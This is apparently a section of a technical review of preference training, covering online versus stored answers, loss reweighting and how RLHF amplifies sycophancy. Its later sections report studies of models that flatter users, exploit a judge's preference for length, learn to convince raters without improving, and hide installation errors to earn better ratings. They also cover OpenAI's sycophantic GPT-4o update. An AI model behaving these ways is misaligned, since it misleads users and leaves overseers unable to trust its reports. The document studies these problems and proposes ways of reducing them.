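An 83% win rate against GPT-4's answers is suspiciously high for an 8-billion-parameter model. Athene-RM-8B tends to give longer answers higher rewards, and answers got longer in the refreshed chat runs. To limit this effect, Lanchantin and colleagues selected the version of each model with the best length-adjusted reward, and the AlpacaEval score is also corrected for length.

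The result also depends on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model refreshed at every step had a win rate of 62.8%, compared with 39.4% for the offline model. (Two columns in the paper's main chat table appear to be swapped, so these figures follow the reading that agrees with a later table.) Fresh answers were still well ahead, but their win rate was 20 points lower than with the usual judge.

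Other tests give more reason for caution. For the table below, GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks, and all the trained models were trained on answers refreshed at every step.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.0% | 27.8% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on chat | 62.8% | 50.4% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on chat and mathematics | 65.6% | 57.1% | 57.3% |
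| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | 43.5% | 56.4% | 67.2% |

After chat training, the small model led a much larger model from the same family by 19 points on AlpacaEval, but it trailed on Arena-Hard and had lost a quarter of its accuracy in mathematics. It had evidently learned much about what the kind of judge used by AlpacaEval prefers. Mixing in problems with checkable answers prevented the loss of accuracy and improved both chat scores.

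The paper gives no mathematics scores for the offline chat model, so fresh sampling may not be the cause. Kim and colleagues trained much less, with three rounds instead of 48 visits to each prompt, and their model's score on school mathematics rose from 75.9% to 77.3%. Long training against one reward model is the more likely cause. Fresh answers do make such training riskier in one respect. If the policy starts producing a style that the judge overrates, the next batch will contain more of it and the judge will label it as preferred again, whereas stored answers don't change with the policy.

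For these reasons, the mathematics results are a better guide to how much fresh answers improve a model's abilities. A program checked the solutions in both training and testing, and refreshing the answers added 3 to 5 points on the two larger tests.

### Why fresh answers might help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, that online methods clearly beat offline ones in experiments on over-optimisation. They then tested whether this was because the stored data covered too few kinds of answer or because the stored answers were worse. Neither explanation was convincing by itself.

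They also found that policies trained offline became better at telling which of two answers is preferred and worse at writing answers, while policies trained online showed the opposite pattern. This helps explain why a DPO model's accuracy at ranking pairs predicts its win rate so poorly.

It is puzzling that fresh sampling helps in classic RLHF, because the reward model that judges the new answers has learned only from the stored pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that going through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy cannot create any. They examined several explanations for why using a reward model nevertheless works better than training the policy directly, and found most support for one based on the difference in difficulty between generating a good answer and verifying one.

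For both models and people, recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Suppose raters prefer proofs without gaps. A reward model only has to learn what a gap looks like, which may take relatively few comparisons. A policy trained directly on the pairs has to learn to write complete proofs, and many policies could fit the pairs without learning to do so. Reinforcement learning narrows the search to policies that score well under some fairly simple reward model. If this account is right, its advantage over direct training should shrink on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as writing it.

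The explanation implies that developers can get part of the benefit without buying new human labels. The experiments above don't measure that part separately, because Athene-RM-8B and ArmoRM are outside reward models trained on other data. Their labels might add information that the stored pairs lack. A developer who trains a reward model on the stored pairs alone should expect a smaller benefit.

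### A model for which stored answers worked better

Tajwar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that methods that sample from the policy are generally preferable. Sun, Li and colleagues discuss that work in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (2025) and find that whether fresh answers are better depends on the model.

Their stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose answers were written by several models. For the fresh pairs, the current policy answered each of the same prompts twice. PairRM, a small model that compares answers, labelled both sets, which kept the judge constant. The team trained three models for two rounds, with every combination of stored and fresh pairs, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

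| First round, second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B, after SFT | Phi-2, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| stored, stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| stored, fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| fresh, stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| fresh, fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, fresh pairs gave Llama 3 three times the gain that stored pairs did, but gave Zephyr only 0.4 times the gain. Order also mattered for Zephyr, which reached 33.3% when the stored pairs came first and 22.2% when they came second.

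Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, the model has learned little about what the judge prefers and rarely writes anything that would score well, so it needs varied answers from elsewhere. In the second, it has learned the basics and benefits more from high-quality answers close to its own. On this account, Llama 3 starts in the second stage because it had already been through preference training, Zephyr enters it after a round of training on stored pairs, and Phi-2 never reaches it.

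They trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3 to test whether variety and quality matter separately from who wrote the answers. A GPT-4 judge preferred a typical Llama answer to UltraFeedback's chosen answer 59% of the time, after correcting for length. The two Llama answers in a pair were also more alike than the two in a stored pair.

| Pairs | Zephyr's gain in the first round | Zephyr's gain after a round of stored pairs |
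|---|---|---|
| stored (UltraFeedback) | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| written by Llama 3 | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| written by Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

The Llama answers were off-policy for Zephyr in both rounds, yet training on them had effects similar to training on fresh answers. This supports the view that the content of the pairs matters more than whether the policy wrote them. In the second round, Zephyr's own answers led to a higher length-corrected win rate than Llama's, but the uncorrected win rates differed by no more than 0.2 points.

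It is less clear that variety is what helped at first. Sun and colleagues measured it by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Two samples from one model tend to be similar in quality as well as in wording, while UltraFeedback pairs the best of four answers with a random other one. Zephyr may have needed pairs in which one answer was clearly better, as the experiments on chosen and rejected answers would suggest. Taking the best and worst of several fresh answers, as the Llama 3.1 experiment and *Humanline* did, would have given a stronger contrast than taking two samples. Sun and colleagues' result therefore understates, by an unknown amount, what fresh answers could do for a weak model.

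They also propose a cheap test for choosing between the two kinds of data:

1. Take about 2,000 prompts, each with its two stored answers.
2. Sample two answers per prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the judge compare each new answer with each stored one.
4. Train on fresh pairs if the policy's answers win more than half of these comparisons, and on stored pairs otherwise.

Before training, Llama 3's answers won 62% of the comparisons with stored answers, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. (The paper's formula gives the stored answers' share of wins, but its algorithm and conclusions are consistent only if the score is the model's share.) The test takes about 3% of the computing time of one pass through the data. Adding Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B gave 15 combinations of model and starting point, and the test picked the better data in 14. The exception was Zephyr after a round of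 training on fresh pairs, when its answers won 58% of comparisons but stored pairs still helped it more.

That record is weaker evidence than it looks. Pythia's win rates were all below 3%, and its two options never differed by more than 0.6 points, which is about the size of the sampling error on 805 prompts. Some of the differences for Phi-2 are also too small to count as evidence. The results for Llama 3 and Zephyr are more convincing, because five of the six predictions were right and the gaps were at least 3 points.

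The test also doesn't require two distinct stages. It measures whose answers the judge prefers, which depends on the stored dataset and the judge as much as on the model, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The results also fit the simpler rule that a model learns more from whichever source writes better answers, provided the two answers in a pair differ enough. This rule agrees with the coverage proofs, in which on-policy training starts slowly if the initial model almost never writes an informative answer.

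The pattern was similar with the hinge loss SLiC-HF, with one exception. When Llama 3 trained on stored pairs and then on fresh ones, its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%, whereas the same sequence with DPO had raised it to 40.6%. The experiment has only one run for each combination, so the drop may have been due to chance. But it does show that fresh answers can't fix a run that the loss has made unstable.

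### Weighting stored pairs by their likelihood

Generating and judging new answers takes time, so several researchers have tried to get the same effect by changing the loss. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from the observation that DPO gives equal importance to pairs the policy might well have written and to pairs it almost never would. Their method, weighted preference optimisation, multiplies each pair's loss by two weights:

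w(chosen) · w(rejected) · DPO loss

Pairs of answers that are more probable under the current policy get larger weights, because they would turn up more often if one sampled pairs from the policy and looked up their labels in the dataset.

If raw probabilities were the weights, the shortest pairs would dominate, because an answer's probability shrinks quickly with length. Using the average probability per token avoids this. If one pair's answers average 0.6 and 0.5 per token, its weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A pair with averages of 0.3 and 0.2 has a weight of 0.06, and so a fifth of the influence.

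*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that weighting answers by the policy's probabilities alone does not correctly adjust for off-policy data. A standard correction would also divide by the probability that the data source wrote the answer. Suppose the source writes answer X nine times as often as answer Y, while the policy writes them equally often. Weighting by the policy's probabilities alone gives X nine times the influence of Y. Dividing by the source's probabilities as well makes their influence equal. But the source's probabilities are often unknown, and the ratio of the policy's probability to the source's can become extreme for long answers.

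Weighted preference optimisation nevertheless improved consistently on DPO in that paper's own experiments. It may help for a simpler reason than the one its inventors gave, since it reduces the influence of text to which the model assigns low probability, whatever the cause.

### Moving the reference model and clipping the ratios

Liu and colleagues go further with *Humanline*, which makes two changes to any loss that has a reference model. First, every k steps, they copy the policy into the reference model just before the next update, so that the reference stays one step behind. Second, they limit each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 before it enters the loss, so a token stops affecting the gradient once it is more than about 4.5 times more or less likely than under the reference.

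The justification comes from prospect theory, a behavioural economics model of how people judge risky choices. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues propose that training should use answers in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be. They argue that fresh samples come closer to this than stored ones, and prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a sampling rule with the same perceptual bias.

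The proof uses a formula that psychologists fitted to choices about money, and the team concedes that nobody has shown that the formula describes how people perceive text. The method also worked in mathematics, where a program gave the rewards, so it can be useful even if that formula doesn't apply to text.

A more mechanical explanation is possible. In the worked example from the description of DPO, the log-ratios were +2 and −3, and the push on the model dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. If the reference model is only one step behind, the log-ratios might instead be +0.1 and −0.1, which gives a margin of 0.02 and a push of 0.495. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly then keep almost their full influence, and nothing holds the model near its starting point.

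Kim and colleagues describe a related effect in REBEL, a method that fits differences in log-ratios to differences in reward scores. If each round measures movement from the previous policy and reaches its exact optimum, then after K rounds the policy is

π(y) proportional to ref(y) · exp(K · r(y)/β)

where ref is the original reference. Ten rounds at a β of 0.1 allow as much movement as a single round at 0.01. Updating the reference therefore loosens the constraint, and clipping supplies a new limit on how much any token can gain from one update to the next.

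This is how the *Humanline* losses performed with Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval:

| Loss and measure | Stored pairs, ordinary loss | Stored pairs, *Humanline* loss | Fresh pairs, ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, length-controlled | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| KTO, length-controlled | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| GRPO, length-controlled | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |
| DPO, uncorrected | 16.1% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
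| KTO, uncorrected | 14.1% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| GRPO, uncorrected | 12.6% | 18.1% | 18.8% |

On the length-controlled measure, models trained on fresh pairs scored 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as models trained on stored ones, and changing the loss closed the whole gap. Without the length correction, the new loss closed most of the gap for GRPO, about 60% for DPO and a tenth for KTO. The *Humanline* models wrote shorter answers than the models trained on fresh pairs, so the claim that they perform equally well depends on how well the length correction works.

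Most of the benefit came from updating the reference, though clipping was necessary to match fresh pairs. The timing of the update also mattered, since TR-DPO, which updates the reference after the policy and so makes the two briefly identical, did much worse. *Humanline* tuned the learning rate and gradient limit for each version but kept β at 0.1 for DPO. Because the method loosens the constraint, an obvious check would be to run ordinary DPO on the stored pairs with a lower β. Without that check, some of the improvement could come from a poorly chosen β.

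The changed loss is attractive because it is faster than training on fresh answers. With GRPO, it took about twice as long as ordinary offline training, while training on fresh answers took more than twelve times as long.

### Where the stored answers came from

One sentence in *Humanline* describes the stored answers as coming from different models, but the appendix specifies that, for the main results, an untouched copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote them and ArmoRM labelled them. The starting model had therefore produced its own training data, and the same reward model judged the stored and the fresh answers. This means the method only had to make up for data that had gone out of date during training, not for data from a different model.

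Liu and colleagues also tried answers from Gemma 2 9B, and the *Humanline* losses again brought Llama 3 to about the level it reached with fresh pairs. The results were less uniform when they trained the larger Gemma 2 27B with DPO. Its length-controlled win rate started at 45.9% and rose to 66.5% with fresh pairs.

| Who wrote the stored answers | Ordinary DPO | *Humanline* DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 48.6% | 56.3% |
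| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 56.6% | 67.5% |

With answers from Llama, changing the loss added 7.7 points, less than half of the advantage of fresh pairs. Keeping ordinary DPO but replacing the answers with Gemma's helped about as much, adding 8.0 points. Only the two changes together matched fresh pairs, and even this combination scored lower on the uncorrected measure, at 61% compared with 74%.

The team therefore limits its claim to stored answers that are likely under the starting model. They sorted the stored pairs by average log-probability per token and trained on each quarter separately. The lowest quarter, where the average token had a probability of roughly 36% to 70%, gave significantly worse results than the others. Unlikely tokens hit the clipping limits more often, so they contribute less to training. The team calls this an empirical regularity and offers no guarantee. The 70% boundary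 comes from one dataset and one model, so developers can't assume it applies generally.

In a mathematics test, the team used the method more modestly, to sample less often while the model still wrote new solutions throughout training. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with GRPO and sampled 64 times as many solutions every 64 steps, instead of one batch at every step. Ordinary GRPO became significantly worse with this schedule. *Humanline* GRPO solved 59.3% of the test problems, the same share as GRPO with a fresh batch at every step. However, the reference had to be updated only every 12 to 24 steps, because updating it at every step made training collapse.

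### When reweighting can replace sampling

Weights and clipping work best when the policy has not moved far from the model that wrote the data. As it moves, fewer stored pairs resemble what it would write. Statisticians measure this loss of useful data with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 500 pairs out of 10,000 have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.01, the effective size is about 700, although the developer paid for 10,000 labels.

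Reweighting the loss can't add an answer that is missing from the data, because a missing answer has no loss to multiply. Suppose the starting model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time, and the dataset holds eight of its attempts at each problem. Only 8% of the problems then have a correct solution to learn from. If training on those problems raises the success rate to 20%, eight new attempts will include a correct one for 83% of the problems, while reweighting would still be limited to the original 8%. A neural network can carry over some of what it learns from one problem to another, which makes the difference smaller, but the stored data can't be used to check whether it has done so correctly.

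This suggests trying a *Humanline*-style loss first if the stored answers come from the starting model or a similar one, the labels are reliable, and the dataset already contains a few good answers to most prompts. Sampling fresh answers is worthwhile once the policy writes better answers than the stored ones. Sun and colleagues' comparison can be used to check this with a few thousand judgements. If the policy almost never writes a good answer, labelling more of its samples won't help much, and a stronger model or a person has to write the first good answers.

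## Evidence from cases where the feedback itself is wrong

Fresh answers help only if the judge prefers the better ones. Sometimes raters prefer an answer because it agrees with them or because they can't see its mistakes, and training then moves the model towards such answers. Sycophancy is the best-studied example, although researchers disagree about how much of it preference training causes.

### How training magnifies a preference for agreement

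Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reward is slightly higher for agreeing than for correcting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much more often the trained model will agree. They used the exact solution of the penalised objective, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(k · r) and then rescales. Here r is the reward and k is the strength of optimisation. If g is 1 for answers that agree and 0 for the others, the frequency of agreement changes by

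Cov(g, exp(k · r)) / average of exp(k · r)

where the covariance and the average both run over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(k · r) than correcting ones.

If a model agrees 40% of the time and agreeing answers receive one extra unit of reward, then with k = 1 their weight becomes 0.4 × e, or 1.09. The weight of the correcting answers stays at 0.6, so agreement rises to 1.09/1.69, or 64%.

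The paper calls this strength β, which is easy to misread because it is the inverse of DPO's β. A larger β means more pressure in their formula and less in DPO's. DPO's common setting of 0.1 corresponds to k = 10, and the difference is large:

| How often raters prefer the agreeing answer | Extra reward for agreeing | Agreement at k = 1 | Agreement at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40% | 40% |
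| 55% | 0.20 | 45% | 83% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 50% | 97% |
| 73% | 1 | 64% | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real runs rarely do. But it shows that even a weak preference in the labels can have a large effect.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident of the facts has little agreement for training to amplify. This holds under weak optimisation. If a model agrees 1% of the time and earns one extra unit of reward for agreeing, its agreement rate rises only to 2.7% at k = 1. At k = 10, the same formula gives 99.6%, so confidence doesn't prevent agreement under strong optimisation.

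Stronger optimisation can reverse the change in agreement. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth, a charming one, has a reward of 3. Correction has the higher average reward, and at k = 0.5 agreement falls from 40% to 35%. At k = 2, the charming answers become so much more likely that agreement rises to 79%. A developer who tests for sycophancy at a low k therefore has to test again after raising it.

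The extra reward for agreeing comes from the labels, and only from those that compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that its sign depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning, so a few lopsided verdicts can outweigh many mild ones. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall, yet the learned reward favours correction.

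To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the team took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each one, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The team then sampled N ordinary answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the mechanism, though best-of-N sampling only selects among a model's outputs and doesn't train it.

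### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

The same analysis yields a repair, which subtracts an amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy closest to the ordinarily trained one, measured by KL divergence, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. They prove that the right penalty is

λ = (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀)

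or zero if that number is negative. Here m₁ is the average of exp(k · r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the worked case λ is 1, and agreement returns to 40%. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities of the correcting answers as ordinary training set them, so the model keeps what it has learned about writing a good correction. Since computing a separate λ for every prompt would be expensive, they also derive a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a false claim.

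Park and colleagues' derivation of the length penalty also works here and gives a DPO loss for such prompts:

−log σ(β · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)] + λ · [A(chosen) − A(rejected)])

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the log-ratio. When λ is 1, a pair where the rater chose agreement over correction starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and a pair where the rater chose correction starts with 0.73.

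This is about as good as a loss-level repair can be, because it targets the fault precisely and changes little else. But unlike counting tokens, which a program can do, applying this penalty requires two judgements about meaning, including whether each answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a judge model or a small classifier, but warn that answers can endorse a view through selective framing, and that training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit its errors.

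Penalising agreement with false claims also requires someone to know which claims are false. The labels don't contain this information, because a rater who shares a user's misconception gives the same label as one who correctly agrees with the user, as in the two-worlds argument. Penalising all agreement would remove this requirement, but the model would then agree less often with users who are correct. Suppose the starting model agrees with a true claim 60% of the time and agreement adds two units of reward. At k = 1, ordinary training raises agreement to 92%, but a blanket penalty of 1 limits it to 80%. Using a fact-checker to identify false claims would change more than the loss, because the fact-checker is a new judge.

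Nobody has yet shown that this minimal penalty works in a full training run. Papadatos and Freedman found in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much the minimal penalty would preserve compared with cruder ones. The minimal penalty also, by design, leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before preference training.

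The labels in the Olmo 3 data already discouraged agreement with false premises, and Blank and colleagues found that the same labels favoured agreement with true ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a true premise, that answer was chosen 87.3% of the time. Sycophancy still more than doubled during DPO. A penalty computed on those stored pairs would have had almost nothing to correct. A penalty on answers the policy writes during training might do more, provided the prompts include users who insist on something false.

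### Whether preference training is to blame

Correcting the preference labels will only partly fix sycophancy if the model was already sycophantic before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures on which higher scores mean more sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine under increasingly forceful rebuttals. Opinion questions by Perez and colleagues measure how often it sides with the user's stated views, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT measures flattering or evasive behaviour in personal advice.

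| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
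| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After SFT alone, every model scored at least 92% of what it scored after preference training. For personal advice, SFT added 27 to 35 points, clearly more than preference training did.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training. By the same calculation, Tülu's base model already had 78% of the final opinion score, because even a neutral model would score 50%. Measured from that neutral point, Tülu had 83% of its opinion sycophancy after SFT and gained the rest from DPO. The SFT data also came partly from larger models that had been through preference training, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so some of what Tülu learned during SFT may have originated in the preference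 labels used to train those models.

They also scored the training data by how strongly it activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. SFT examples scored about as high as preference examples in two of the three families, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. This comparison is weak evidence about DPO, which learns from the contrast between two answers. In the preference data, chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, so that contrast did favour sycophancy.

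Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one setting, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

A model's lead, the log-odds of its own answer against the suggested one, measures its firmness. The push, the amount by which a suggestion reduces that lead, measures the suggestion's influence. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes by 1.5, so the answer changes. If further training raises the lead to 5 and the push to 3, the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion has twice as much influence as before. Post-training multiplied the measured leads by roughly 2 to 20,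 so suggestions can gain influence even while the model changes its answer less often.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Before post-training, they already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong, and more still to a user who insisted. Yao and colleagues compared ten such rankings before and after post-training across the model families and four datasets, and the direction was the same in 196 of 200 cases.

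By contrast, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three testable base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always did on the questions where they were firmest. The released models dropped over half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. If the user named an alternative, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. One base model, Llama 3.1, also switched about half the time, so post-training isn't the only source even of this behaviour.

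The new habit appeared at the SFT stage. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues, using SycEval, and Blank and colleagues, using a different test, both found that sycophancy fell in Tülu 3 and rose in Olmo 3. Olmo 3's rise was 3 points on SycEval and 20 in Blank's test. The SycEval rise was probably smaller because its rebuttals include arguments and citations, and the SFT model already gave way to them 60% of the time. Three teams with different tests thus found that preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the recipe.

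### What the labels reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the human labels directly. A judge model rated how agreeable each answer was on a seven-point scale and assessed whether the user's claim was valid. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. Community Alignment is a dataset with annotators from five countries.

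| Comparisons | Helpful and Harmless | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreeing was right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that raters simply reward flattery. In a large exception, however, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. The calculation above shows how far optimisation could magnify such a preference. The audit involved no model training, so it doesn't show how much of the preference a model would learn.

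The audit suggests giving less weight to the kinds of comparison in which raters wrongly reward agreement. This takes little work once somebody has marked which claims are valid, which the agreement penalty also requires. The contrast between the datasets also suggests changing who labels the data and what they are asked to do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is likely to believe the prompt's mistaken claim. Nobody has tested this, but a developer could do so by having independent raters judge the same pairs.

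Even if sycophancy comes mainly from SFT, preference training can still be a good place to fix it. Training on ordinary preference data lowered two of the three SycEval scores by 5 to 6 points. The useful pairs contrast an answer that gives way with one that holds its position, in conversations where the user is sometimes wrong and sometimes right. Without the cases where the user is right, the model could learn to reject every correction. Deference to claims in the prompt is partly sensible, but it starts in pretraining, so a developer who wants to change it should also look at the earlier data.

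### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the problem in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

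The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased sycophancy further because it can favour agreeable answers.

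This can happen without any change to the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores correction 1 point above agreement, while user ratings score agreement 1.5 points above correction. With weights of 70% and 30%, correction leads by 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25, but with equal weights, agreement leads by 0.25. Restoring the original weights would fix this model because the main signal still scores correction higher. A developer who had only the user ratings could not fix it this way. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the individual changes, so the real causes are less certain than in this example.

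Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No deployment test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions. The user trial couldn't provide an independent check because it measured much the same approval that the new reward signal encouraged.

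OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version of the model. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good, and let some users opt in to early testing.

Some sycophancy appears only once a model is in use. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with a short profile of the user placed directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all of them, by 7 points on average and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. Developers therefore need to test models with such profiles, because tests without them can miss much of the sycophancy.

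### Errors that raters cannot see

A rater can also prefer a wrong answer for lack of time or information. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether training makes this worse. Given about 3 to 10 minutes, raters judged answers that models gave to reading questions and programming problems before and after RLHF, and the researchers compared these judgments with the known solutions. The paper reports that training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Some of the programs were partly wrong yet passed every test the raters wrote, and were also harder to read.

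This result is now weak evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They report that the reward in the programming task came from running the two easiest tests for each problem, with no human judgement involved, so a program that handled only simple cases could earn it. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they do dispute that these experiments demonstrated it.

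The theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who see only part of what a model did, and proves that RLHF can then lead the model to hide failures or go to unnecessary lengths to display its successes.

Suppose an assistant installs software and succeeds 70% of the time. The rater sees the text on the screen but can't inspect the computer, and gives 0 points if an error message appears and 1 if none does. An assistant that lets errors appear averages 0.7. One that suppresses all error messages averages 1, although it succeeds no more often and leaves users unaware of the failures. Training on these ratings therefore reinforces hiding errors, even though each rating is reasonable given what the rater saw.

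The paper's proposed remedy is to include the rater's limited view in the model of how labels arise. A developer who knows that the second assistant suppresses errors can treat its clean screen as a mixture of 70% successes and 30% failures, worth 0.7 points on average. Hiding errors then gives no advantage. This correction leaves the labels unchanged, and proof-of-concept experiments suggest that it can improve performance. But the developer has to know what each rater saw and what they assumed about the parts they didn't see. If two outcomes always look the same to the rater, no such correction can reveal which one people would prefer. Where a full log exists, showing it to the rater would be simpler.

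### More labels, better judges and different prompts

Collecting more labels from the same raters reduces random error, but not a bias the raters share. Suppose careful raters would prefer the answer that agrees with the user in 45% of comparisons, but a developer's raters share a bias that raises this to 55%. With 100 labels, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so the developer can't tell which answer people prefer. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about 1 point, and the developer becomes confident that people prefer the agreeing answer, even though careful raters would more often choose the other one.

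Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could cause a shared shift of this kind. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no data yet. The usual check, whether raters agree with one another, would not detect such a shift or any other bias that raters share, including the systematic label errors that a constant flip rate could not correct for.

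Better judges change the verdict on the same answers. One way to improve judging is to combine people with AI, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that this works only if the two make different errors and there is a way to exploit the difference. Suppose an AI judge is confident on 70% of items and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the rest. Alone, it is right 84.5% of the time. If people are right on 80% of both kinds of item, sending them the uncertain ones raises accuracy to 90.5%. If people are also right on only 60% of the uncertain items, there is no gain.

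*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports Google DeepMind fact-checking tests in which dividing the work by the AI's confidence in this way was more accurate than using people or the AI alone. Giving people an AI assistant improved their accuracy further. People relied too much on the assistant when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed search results and evidence without a verdict. This kind of assistance directly addresses raters' lack of time and information, which reweighting their old verdicts cannot do. It would help less with flattery, where raters may know the facts and still prefer the kinder answer.

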